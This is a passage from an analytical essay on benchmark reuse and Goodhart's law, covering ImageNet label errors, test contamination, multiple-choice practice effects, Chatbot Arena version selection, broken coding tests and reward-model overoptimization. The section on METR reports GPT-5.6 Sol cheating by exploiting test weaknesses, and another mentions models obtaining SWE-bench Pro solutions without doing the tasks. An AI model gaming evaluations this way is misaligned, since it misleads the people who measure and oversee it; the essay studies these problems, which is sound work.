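| DINOv3 | 86.5 | 87.7 | 94.1 | 35.9 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7 | 89.0 | 94.2 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 80.9 | 46.1 |

From EfficientNetV2 to EVA-02, ImageNet accuracy rose by 4.3 points on the original labels and 3.2 points on the new ones, so about three-quarters of the gain carried over to the new labels. Almost all of that gain came from pictures whose original label was acceptable. Where the original label was wrong, EVA-02 was no better than EfficientNetV2 on single-label pictures and only about a point better on the others.

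The published figures also give a rough estimate of how often EVA-02 repeats wrong labels. It matched the original label on about 43,940 pictures. On the pictures where the original label is valid, it gave an acceptable answer about 42,570 times, so at least 1,370 of its matches must be with labels the new annotators rejected. That is a third of the 4,150 wrong labels on pictures that do show an ImageNet object. Not all of these matches come from learning the quirks of ImageNet's labels, since some species look almost identical and the model may have made the same mistake as the original annotators. The new annotators weren't wildlife experts either, and may have rejected some correct labels.

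The new labels also change the ranking. SigLIP2-g overtakes EfficientNetV2, and so does a smaller SigLIP2 model that had been more than a point behind. This limits Hardt's thesis, because when models trained on different data have close scores, their ranking can depend on which labels are used. It doesn't contradict the ImageNot result, which compared designs trained on the same data.

Volkov and colleagues also conclude that ImageNetV2 and five other test sets derived from ImageNet contain more label errors than ImageNet itself. They took images on which two very different models agreed and counted how often the models' shared answer contradicted the label. The rate was 11.2% on ImageNetV2 and 4.7% on ImageNet. But they used corrected labels for ImageNet and uncorrected ones for ImageNetV2, so although the comparison shows that ImageNetV2 has many label errors, it doesn't show that ImageNetV2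 has more than ImageNet had before correction.

### Whether optimization made the proxy worse

ImageNet's label errors date from its creation, so optimization didn't cause them, but it did make them matter more. When models were wrong on 40% of pictures, nearly any improvement in recognizing objects raised the score, and a one-point gain on ImageNet meant a gain of about one point when models were scored against better labels. By 2020, among the strongest models, it meant a gain of little more than half a point. On the practical datasets, ImageNet gains had mostly stopped helping earlier, at around 70% ImageNet accuracy.

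In most of these comparisons the target kept rising or levelled off. In a few it fell, which would be a strong Goodhart effect. Kornblith and colleagues found one such case by accident. When they first tested networks that other researchers had published, ImageNet accuracy hardly predicted performance on the other datasets. They traced the problem to four common training choices, including label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of the given label. Together these choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, generally for the better. But when the network's weights were kept fixed, the same choices lowered accuracy on the other datasets by about as much as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks. The correlation of 0.99 appeared only after Kornblith and colleagues had retrained every network without these choices. Fine-tuning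 the networks on the other datasets removed most of the damage.

Training for longer on ImageNet's noisy labels had a similar but much smaller effect. When Beyer and colleagues trained ResNet-152 for 270 passes through the data instead of 90, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 78.3% on the original labels and fell from 84.1% to 83.8% on the new ones. Differences this small could be chance. With 900 passes, accuracy fell on both, to 77.1% and 82.3%. They then removed the roughly 10% of training pictures whose labels conflicted with a strong model's predictions, and allowed the network to assign several labels to one picture. After 900 passes, it reached 79.3% on the original labels and 84.5% on the new ones. Since they changed only the training, the drop in accuracy from long training must have come largely from the training labels, not reuse of the test set.

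## Reused benchmarks for language models and agents

The image models in the replication studies learned from a shared training set, so researchers could raise their scores only through better designs and settings. The developers of a language model also choose its training data, which usually includes a large part of the public web. This weakens one explanation for the good results on ImageNet, which is that a short recipe limits overfitting. It does so only if the person who follows the recipe knows nothing about the test set. "Train on the web" is a very short recipe, but it doesn't limit overfitting if the test questions are on the web.

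A language model's score can mislead for any of four reasons: the training data contained the test questions, the developer prepared the model for that type of question, the developer tested many versions and published only the best score, or the grading is wrong. Of these, only the third comes close to adaptive overfitting as defined here. The other three can inflate a score the first time anyone runs the test.

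### Test questions in the training data

GSM8k is a collection of 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment modelled on the ImageNet replication. The researchers had people write new problems in the style of GSM8k, without using language models, and called the result GSM1k.

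Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and had to produce a new one that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the reviews. The researchers kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that their answers were about as large as those in GSM8k.

They also checked whether the new problems were harder. When people had to pick out the one new problem among four old ones, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. These are rough checks, since each average rests on about 60 solved problems, but neither suggests that GSM1k is harder.

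Every model lost 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2, but on GSM1k some models lost up to 8 points and others lost nothing, depending largely on who had made the model. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored about the same on both sets. For a model with 80% accuracy, chance alone can produce a difference of about three points either way, so a small drop in one model means little, but a drop in almost every model of a family is less likely to be chance.

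If contamination is the cause, the models with the largest drops should also assign the highest probabilities to the text of the old test, GSM8k. Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.36 between that probability and the drop, which is statistically significant but modest. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a very high probability and hardly overfitted, although their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data.

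Zhang and colleagues therefore think contamination is only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on problems very similar to GSM8k's, or chosen the final version of a model by its GSM8k score. Choosing by score would be adaptive overfitting, but it probably can't explain the largest drops. If 100 versions were equally good and made independent errors, the luckiest would score about three points above the average on a test of this size. The gain would be smaller in practice because versions of the same model share many of their errors.

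Even the overfitted models could solve new problems. Phi-2's score fell 6 points, but it still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many problems as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

The leading models' results are less reassuring than they look. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models may have seen GSM8k problems too, but can solve similar problems without having seen them. They note that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Mistral seems unlikely to have kept the test out of only that model's training data. If a model can solve 95% of new problems, contamination can add at most five points to its score, but it could add more on a harder test.

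SWE-bench Verified, one such test, consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. The projects and the fixes their programmers eventually wrote are public.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for contamination in GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI had GPT-5 question each of them about every problem for 15 turns, trying different approaches. All three reproduced details of some problem descriptions or official fixes word for word, which they could hardly have done without seeing them in training.

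OpenAI does not estimate how much this raised scores, but it reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems (6.2% of the benchmark) that OpenAI considered almost impossible, for example because the hidden tests required a name that the description never mentioned. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, or 30 problems. Memorized fixes could in principle account for a gain of that size, although GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the missing details, and earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

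### Practice for the type of question

A developer can remove every test question from the training data and still prepare a model for the test. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes contamination from "biased overtraining" on the kind of task being tested, and treats both as ways to deceive the evaluation. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls the practice "training on the test task" and considers it acceptable, or at least unavoidable. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer examples to the training data, or try several mixtures of data and keep the one that does best on benchmarks. However, some developers do much more of this than others, which distorts comparisons between their models.

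To measure the distortion, they took 56 models and compared those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. Newer models might do better simply because their developers had used more computing power, so the researchers fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N.

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the point at which the model starts to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. The lead was 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8k.

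The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material for each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests to prepare for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems to prepare for GSM8k. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little, and the newer models' lead disappeared on both tests.

Another experiment helps separate practice from memorization. ARC tests science questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense. Researchers usually score both by checking which of four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also presented them in MMLU's format, in which the model sees all four answers and picks a letter.

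| Test | Format | Newer models' lead | Lead after identical fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Pick a letter | 7 points | None |
| MMLU | Most probable continuation | None | Not tested |
| ARC | Most probable continuation | None | Not tested |
| ARC | Pick a letter | 12 points | None |
| HellaSwag | Most probable continuation | None | Not tested |
| HellaSwag | Pick a letter | 11 points | None |

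("None" means that the difference was small and not statistically significant.)

Newer models led on ARC and HellaSwag only when they had to pick a letter, so they had mostly learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. Memorizing the MMLU questions should have given them no particular advantage on these two benchmarks, and knowing more facts should have put them ahead in both formats.

This is not adaptive overfitting, because a fresh set of MMLU questions in the same format would show the same lead. The ability is real, but on MMLU it isn't the one people think the test measures. GSM8k is less clear, because a model that has practised on thousands of maths problems really is better at solving them, and someone who uses it without further training will benefit. But the developer hasn't found a more efficient way to build a model, even though a higher score at equal computing power seems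 to show that. After identical fine-tuning, the apparent progress since November 2023 in accuracy for a given amount of computing power was about six times smaller.

Differences in practice also affect rankings. The Qwen 1.5 models seemed clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia before the adjustment, but afterwards no family was better than the others at equal computing power.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the remedy on a larger scale. They fine-tuned each of 61 models separately on the training data of each of 24 benchmarks, which gave 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then compared the model rankings across benchmarks, both with and without fine-tuning.

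Their measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without preparation, the average tau was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs. With preparation, it was 0.76, or agreement on 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It had been low even between tests of similar skills, such as the two maths benchmarks, whose tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

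Hardt's view that rankings carry over between datasets therefore seems to hold for these language models once they have the same preparation. ImageNot met that condition because Salaudeen and Hardt trained every design from scratch on the same pictures.

The remedy has limits. The largest of the 61 models has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, and outsiders can fine-tune a company's private model only if the company lets them. The remedy also shows only which model would be best after further training. Someone who plans to use a model without further training may reasonably prefer one that has already been trained for the task.

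### Publishing only the best version

Chatbot Arena uses prompts from its visitors instead of a fixed set of questions. Visitors type in any prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. By 2025 Chatbot Arena had become the best-known ranking of chatbots.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million of these contests and found that the site had let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies, as they acknowledge. Cohere also submitted private versions of its own to measure the benefit of choosing among several.

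The expected benefit is easy to estimate. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model rated Δ points above its opponent wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

When a version's win rate is near 50%, one more percentage point adds about 7 rating points. Suppose a version has 3,000 contests against opponents of equal strength. Its win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√3,000, or 0.9 percentage points, so its rating has a standard error of about 6 points. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest measured rating will on average be about 2.0 standard errors above their true rating.

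| Versions tested | Average inflation, 1,000 contests each | Average inflation, 3,000 contests each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 3 | 9 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |

The contest counts are invented, and the calculation ignores ties. A 13-point advantage means winning fewer than two extra contests in 100, which matters only when the leading models have similar ratings.

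In practice, the versions won't be equally good. Suppose their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each again takes part in 3,000 contests. The highest-rated version will then score about 24 points above the average version, of which about 17 points are real and 7 are luck. So testing many versions inflates the published rating, but it also finds a better model, at least by voters' standards.

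Of the problems in this section, the 7 points of luck come closest to adaptive overfitting, because the company chooses a model by its score and then publishes that score. The match isn't exact, since no two versions answer the same prompts and new votes arrive after the release. If the site counted only those new votes, the luck would disappear and the real improvement would remain. Choosing a model by its score is also much simpler than the attacks Allouah and Duchi ran on benchmarks with several criteria.

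Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. If a company could test only three versions in total, the average inflation in the table would fall from 13 points to 5. A limit on simultaneous tests would reduce it less, because a company could keep testing three versions at a time for months. Publishing every score would at least let readers count the attempts and adjust for luck.

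Companies that take part in many contests also collect many prompts and votes, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. To test the effect of training on this data, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts like those on the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

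This extra training is again practice for the task, and the gain on Arena-like prompts is probably real. Singh and colleagues argue that it leads to models that suit the Arena instead of better models in general. ArenaHard measures performance only on Arena-like prompts, so to test that claim we would also need to know whether the training made the model better or worse at other work.

### Tests that mark answers wrongly

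To decide whether code is correct, the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses tests that the project's programmers wrote to check their own fix, so a different correct fix may fail. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of those audited, or about 82.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For instance, one test tried to load a function by a name that wasn't in the description, so a working program that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and another 5.1% had other faults.

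The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI picked because its o3 model failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and an impossible problem is much more likely to end up in that group. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems. If none of them could be solved, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9%.

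Contamination also helps a model more when the tests are faulty. For example, a model can't know which function name the tests require unless it remembers the official fix. Once models have solved most of the fair problems, many of those left to solve are flawed. The recent gain of 30 problems is much smaller than the 82 flawed ones, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether models had become better programmers. OpenAI goes further and concludes that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world software development.

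In February 2026, OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete official fix word for word. By July it had withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

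An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and by their judgments 249 were broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as thoroughly, so more may be broken.

Many tests were too strict or required things the description left out, as in SWE-bench Verified, which lowers scores. Others checked too little, which raises scores because an incomplete fix could pass. Insufficient checking was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agents.

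The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or from about 170 solved tasks to about 587, and broken tasks can't account for the whole gain. By the engineers' count in the audit, 249 tasks are broken and 482 are sound. Even if the later model passed every broken task and the earlier model passed none, the later model would still have solved 338 of the sound tasks, or 70%, compared with 170, or 35%, for the earlier one.

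By the same figures, the later model solved 587 tasks, but only 482 are sound, so it passed at least 105 that the engineers considered broken. Even if it passed all 69 or so whose main problem was tests that checked too little, at least 36 remain that should have been hard to pass. The model may have inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or the official fix may have been in its training data. The engineers may also have judged the tasks too strictly.

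Contamination and cheating could affect the sound tasks as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had obtained solutions without doing the tasks. The increase from 35% to 70% shows that broken tasks alone don't explain the progress, but it doesn't reliably measure how much the models improved at programming.

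These faults aren't adaptive overfitting, because they existed before anyone had tuned a model on the benchmarks, just as ImageNet's wrong labels did. A fresh set of tasks with tests from the same kind of source would probably have the same faults.

### When a model breaks the rules

Some tests run correctly but let a model score high without doing the task as intended. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

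METR measures how long skilled people take to complete each task in its collection, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a weakness in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

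| How METR counted the attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers are the same in every row. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success gives the model credit for work it hasn't done. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for a strong model.

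According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. An earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had already reached a horizon of at least 16 hours. With so few long tasks, METR could not have measured a horizon of 70 hours with much confidence, even without any cheating.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judges that GPT-5.6 Sol is not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks, but it bases this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI shared. A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

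The cheating isn't adaptive overfitting as defined here, because it doesn't depend on anyone having chosen the model by its earlier scores on these tasks. Optimization may still have caused it, if training rewarded similar shortcuts on other tasks, but METR's results can't show whether that happened. New tasks wouldn't solve the problem if the model could cheat on them in the same way. To detect the cheating, METR had to examine how the model got its answers, and any cheating attempt it missed would have counted as a success in all three estimates.

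## What the findings say about Goodhart's law

Researchers spent roughly a decade choosing image classifiers by their scores on the same pictures. If optimizing a proxy usually harms the target, population accuracy should eventually have fallen, or at least stopped rising. Instead, models that gained on the old test sets generally gained on the new ones too. This suggests an argument about proxies in general:

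1. Researchers optimized test accuracy hard and for years, with publications and careers at stake.
2. Test accuracy is only a proxy for population accuracy.
3. Population accuracy kept rising along with it, so there was not even a weak Goodhart effect.
4. Strong Goodhart effects are therefore not automatic, and we should be slower to expect them from other proxies.

The result also surprised experts in the field. The blog post *train test split* (2025) quotes Recht as saying he "was frankly flabbergasted by the results".

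Hardt comes close to this argument when he says that benchmarks have worked despite Goodhart's law, but he doesn't use that claim to predict how other proxies will behave.

The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein takes nearly the opposite view. He treats overfitting as the typical example of a "strong version" of Goodhart's law, which holds that if people optimize a measure effectively, whatever it was meant to measure will get worse. He thinks this holds extremely broadly in machine learning and expects it to hold in schools, markets and politics too. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that, because of Goodhart's law, there should be a limit on how hard developers optimize general-purpose AI.

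Sohl-Dickstein's main example is a different kind of overfitting, though. His proxy is performance on the training set and his target is accuracy on the test set, so the replication studies don't test his example directly. Even in his example, fitting the training data perfectly doesn't always do harm. He fits three models to the same ten data points. The model with 4 parameters passes near the points. The model with 10, just enough to hit every point, swings wildly between them, while the model with 10,000 also hits every point but stays smooth in between. El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise note that modern neural networks usually do best when they are large enough to fit their training data perfectly.

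So the first half of the conclusion, that strong effects are not automatic, seems right. The second half is harder to defend because it depends on how closely test scores resemble other proxies and how hard researchers actually optimize for those scores.

### A proxy whose only error is sampling error

The test score of a model fixed in advance differs from its population accuracy only by sampling error, which is extremely rarely large. By the standard guarantee, such a model has less than one chance in 65 million of scoring three percentage points too high on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures. The organizer can halve the typical error by using four times as many pictures.

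Most proxies don't have this property. Citation counts are a poor measure of a scientist's quality partly because some fields cite more than others and some scientists are better at attracting attention. Counting citations over more years would not remove either problem.

This makes the second premise true but misleading. Test accuracy comes from a random sample of the target, unlike most of the proxies people worry about.

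The boosting attack shows that someone who builds models from test scores can turn tiny sampling errors into a gap of tens of points between test accuracy and true accuracy. That didn't happen on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so the findings reflect how researchers behave or which models they tend to try. They may not hold for a different optimizer using the same test set.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

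In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four separate mechanisms. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2018), David Manheim then helped him turn the idea into a paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018).

| Kind | How the proxy fails | Example on a test set |
|---|---|---|
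| Regressional | Picking high values of the proxy also picks lucky errors | The best of many models owes part of its lead to chance |
| Extremal | Very high values occur in unusual conditions, where the proxy no longer tracks the target | Models above some score get there by tricks that fail on other pictures |
| Causal | Someone raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the target | A developer trains on the test questions |
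| Adversarial | Someone with a different aim learns what the proxy is and exploits it | An attacker submits random labels to work out the answers |

Any of these could have shown up in the replication studies, since each would raise scores on the old test sets more than on the new ones. But on the image benchmarks, only the regressional kind had much chance to occur.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between the regressional and extremal kinds to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. In the extremal case, optimization pushes us out of the range where we observed the correlation. A random test set leaves little room for this. It uses the same kind of pictures and labels for a model with 95% accuracy as for one with 60%, so the test still applies to models with high scores.

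A causal failure requires someone to act on the score directly. Picking a finished model because of its score doesn't change how well that model classifies pictures, so selection alone can't cause this kind of failure. Training on test questions can cause it, and this did affect some language models. An adversarial failure requires someone whose goal differs from the benchmark's, and most people who tuned image classifiers wanted them to recognize pictures well.

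The studies are therefore mainly evidence about the mildest kind of Goodhart effect. *Embedded Agency* illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind the easiest to beat, because we can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much of a high value is luck.

### How much of a lead is real

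Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this correction. Let X be the target and Z an independent error, both normally distributed, and suppose that we observe only their sum. If Z averages zero, the expected target for an observed value x is

E[X] + (x − E[X]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction at the end is the share of an observed lead that we should expect to be real. For an ImageNet model with 76% accuracy, the sampling error on 50,000 images has a standard deviation of 0.19 percentage points. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 7 points, as they might in a list running from AlexNet to the best later networks, the fraction is 49 / (49 + 0.036), or about 99.9%. Among close rivals whose standard deviation is only 0.3 points, the fraction is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.036), or about 71%. A model that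 scores one point above the average of such a group is probably about 0.7 points better than that average.

The share depends heavily on the size of the test.

| Test set | Sampling error (points) | Real share, spread of 7 points | Spread of 1 point | Spread of 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 images, 76% accuracy | 0.19 | 99.9% | 96% | 71% |
| 10,000 images, 90% accuracy | 0.30 | 99.8% | 92% | 50% |
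| 500 problems, 80% accuracy | 1.8 | 94% | 24% | 3% |

The test in the last row is the same size as SWE-bench Verified. On a test that small, a narrow lead among closely matched models is almost no evidence that the leader is better, even if nobody has ever tuned on it.

Similarity between models also increases the share of a lead that is real. If, for any two ImageNet models, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of the images, the models share most of their sampling error, and only about 0.1 points of it differs from model to model. For a spread of 0.3 points, this raises the real share of a lead from 71% to 90%.

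The fraction is always positive, so as long as normal, independent noise is the only problem, a higher score always means a higher expected target. Our estimate of the winner's accuracy will be too high, but the winner is still the best choice. Such noise therefore can't produce a strong Goodhart effect or a plateau.

### What happens with wilder errors

The result can be very different with other kinds of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated how the target changes as we keep only the options with the highest proxy values, still assuming that the error is independent of the target.

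| Distribution of the target | Distribution of the error | As selection gets stricter, the target |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | rises, then levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | rises, then falls back towards its original average |
| Power law | Power law with a much thinner tail | keeps rising |

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. Under a normal distribution they soon become practically impossible, while under a power law they are only uncommon, as with very large fortunes or earthquakes.

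The fall happens because the larger a power-law error has to be to pass a threshold, the further it tends to exceed that threshold. For example, if an error has a density proportional to 1/x⁴ above some minimum, errors of at least x average 1.5x. Suppose we accept only options with a proxy value of at least 3. An option with a target value of 1 then needs an error of at least 2, so accepted options with that target value have an average error of 3 and an average proxy value of 4. An option with a target value of 0 needs an error of at least 3, so the average proxy value for those accepted is 4.5. Among the accepted options, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher proxy values.

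If we raise the threshold far enough, almost every option that passes does so because its error is enormous, and how well it does on the target hardly matters. The options we accept are then no better on average than options picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove similar results for broad classes of distributions. If the error is independent of the target and has a light enough tail, and the target has no upper limit, strict selection can raise the target without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, the target returns to its starting average as selection becomes stricter, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

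They focus mainly on language models, which developers often train with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They show that this penalty doesn't solve the problem when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. A model can occasionally produce an answer that the proxy vastly overrates and behave normally the rest of the time. Its average proxy score can then be arbitrarily high, even though the model has hardly changed.

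In these models, when errors are independent of the target, the worst outcome is losing everything that optimization had gained. The target can end up below its starting point only if the error depends on it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, and the target falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi give another, in which large errors tend to come with low values of the target. Strict selection then drives the target to its minimum even when the error has a light tail, and the lighter the tail, the faster this happens.

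A test score is an average of many right-or-wrong results, so its error has a very thin tail, at least for models fixed in advance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that with normal errors, a proxy stays informative as long as we select more than about e^(−1/(2ε²)) of the options, where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the target. If these standard deviations are 0.19 and 7 points, the share is about e^(−670), which is far too small for anyone to reach. If they are 0.19 and 0.3 points, it is about 29%, so scores soon become a poor guide to the order of the very best models, though the model with the highest score is still the best choice.

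All of this weakens the argument from benchmarks. Provided that researchers didn't build their models out of the scores, people who believe strong Goodhart effects are common and people who believe they are rare should both have predicted a rising line on a plot of old and new scores, so the result does little to decide between them.

### How much pressure researchers applied

According to Manheim and Garrabrant, how much Goodhart effects matter depends on how much power people put into optimizing the proxy. For simple selection, we can measure this power in bits. Picking one of two options takes one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of options. Picking the best of 10,000 models takes about 13 bits, and picking the best of a million takes about 20.

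Picking the best of 10,000 models amounts to about thirteen bits of selection, which can't inflate a score much when sampling error is as small as ImageNet's. If the models were equally good and made independent mistakes, the luckiest would score about 3.9 standard errors too high, or 0.7 points. This is less than the one-point margin of error on the new ImageNet pictures, so the new test set could barely have detected the inflation even if selection had rewarded only luck.

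This figure is too low for a whole community, because researchers build on earlier winners as well as picking the best of a batch. The complete recipes that Arora and Zhang wrote down took up to 1,032 bits, though presumably most of those bits describe good design choices. Writing out the labels of all 50,000 validation images would take about 500,000 bits.

Training puts far more pressure on a set of examples than repeated testing does, because it adjusts millions of weights to match the labels. The test pictures influenced the models only through the people who read the scores. Most of the optimization in a decade of research acted on the training set, and researchers could use the separate test set to detect when that had gone wrong. The first premise, that the test set was under intense optimization, is therefore weaker than it looks.

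### Reward models

Low selection pressure can't be the whole explanation, because some proxies fail under about the same amount. The best-studied example is the reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use its predictions as a proxy for human judgment when they train a chatbot.

Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of these labels, and then optimized a language model against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model's weights step by step to raise its proxy scores.

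With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. This is a strong Goodhart effect. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimized model had moved from the original by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed

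- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The first term gives the initial gain, and the second gives the loss that eventually exceeds it. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. If the curves hold beyond those points, the model ends up worse than it was before optimization.

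For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would be 0.90 for the best of 10 answers, peak at 1.25 for the best of about 1,400, and fall to 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results for values up to 60,000.

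The best of 60,000 is about 10 nats. According to OpenAI, the true objective also typically began to fall at around 10 nats of reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization. By the same formula, picking the best of 10,000 ImageNet models is 8.2 nats. The comparison is rough, since Gao and colleagues warn that equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimization under different methods. But best-of-n, like choosing the top model on a benchmark, just picks the highest scorer, so the type of error probably matters more here than the amount of selection.

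Gao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the shrinkage formula. Simple noise would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy but could never make it fall, so its fall must come from a worse kind of noise or from something else. They mainly blame the extremal Goodhart effect. Suppose longer answers were always better in the examples used to train the reward model. The model may learn to reward length itself, and the optimized chatbot will then write answers far longer than any that people compared. More judgments of ordinary answers wouldn't necessarily correct this, whereas a larger test set does reduce sampling error.

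*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* links α to the regressional Goodhart effect and β mainly to the extremal one. In the paper's online discussion, the team wrote that some of the regressional part can be separated cleanly but the rest is "a bit blurry".

Heavy tails are a less likely cause. When Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Even when they searched for overrated strings of text, they found only modest rewards, and a chatbot would almost never write those strings. Gao and colleagues used different reward models, but the result suggests that a true score can fall without rare, huge errors. Kwa and colleagues' more optimistic theorems also require errors to be independent of quality, which they doubt is true of real reward models.

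### Later work on reward models

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted these results, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

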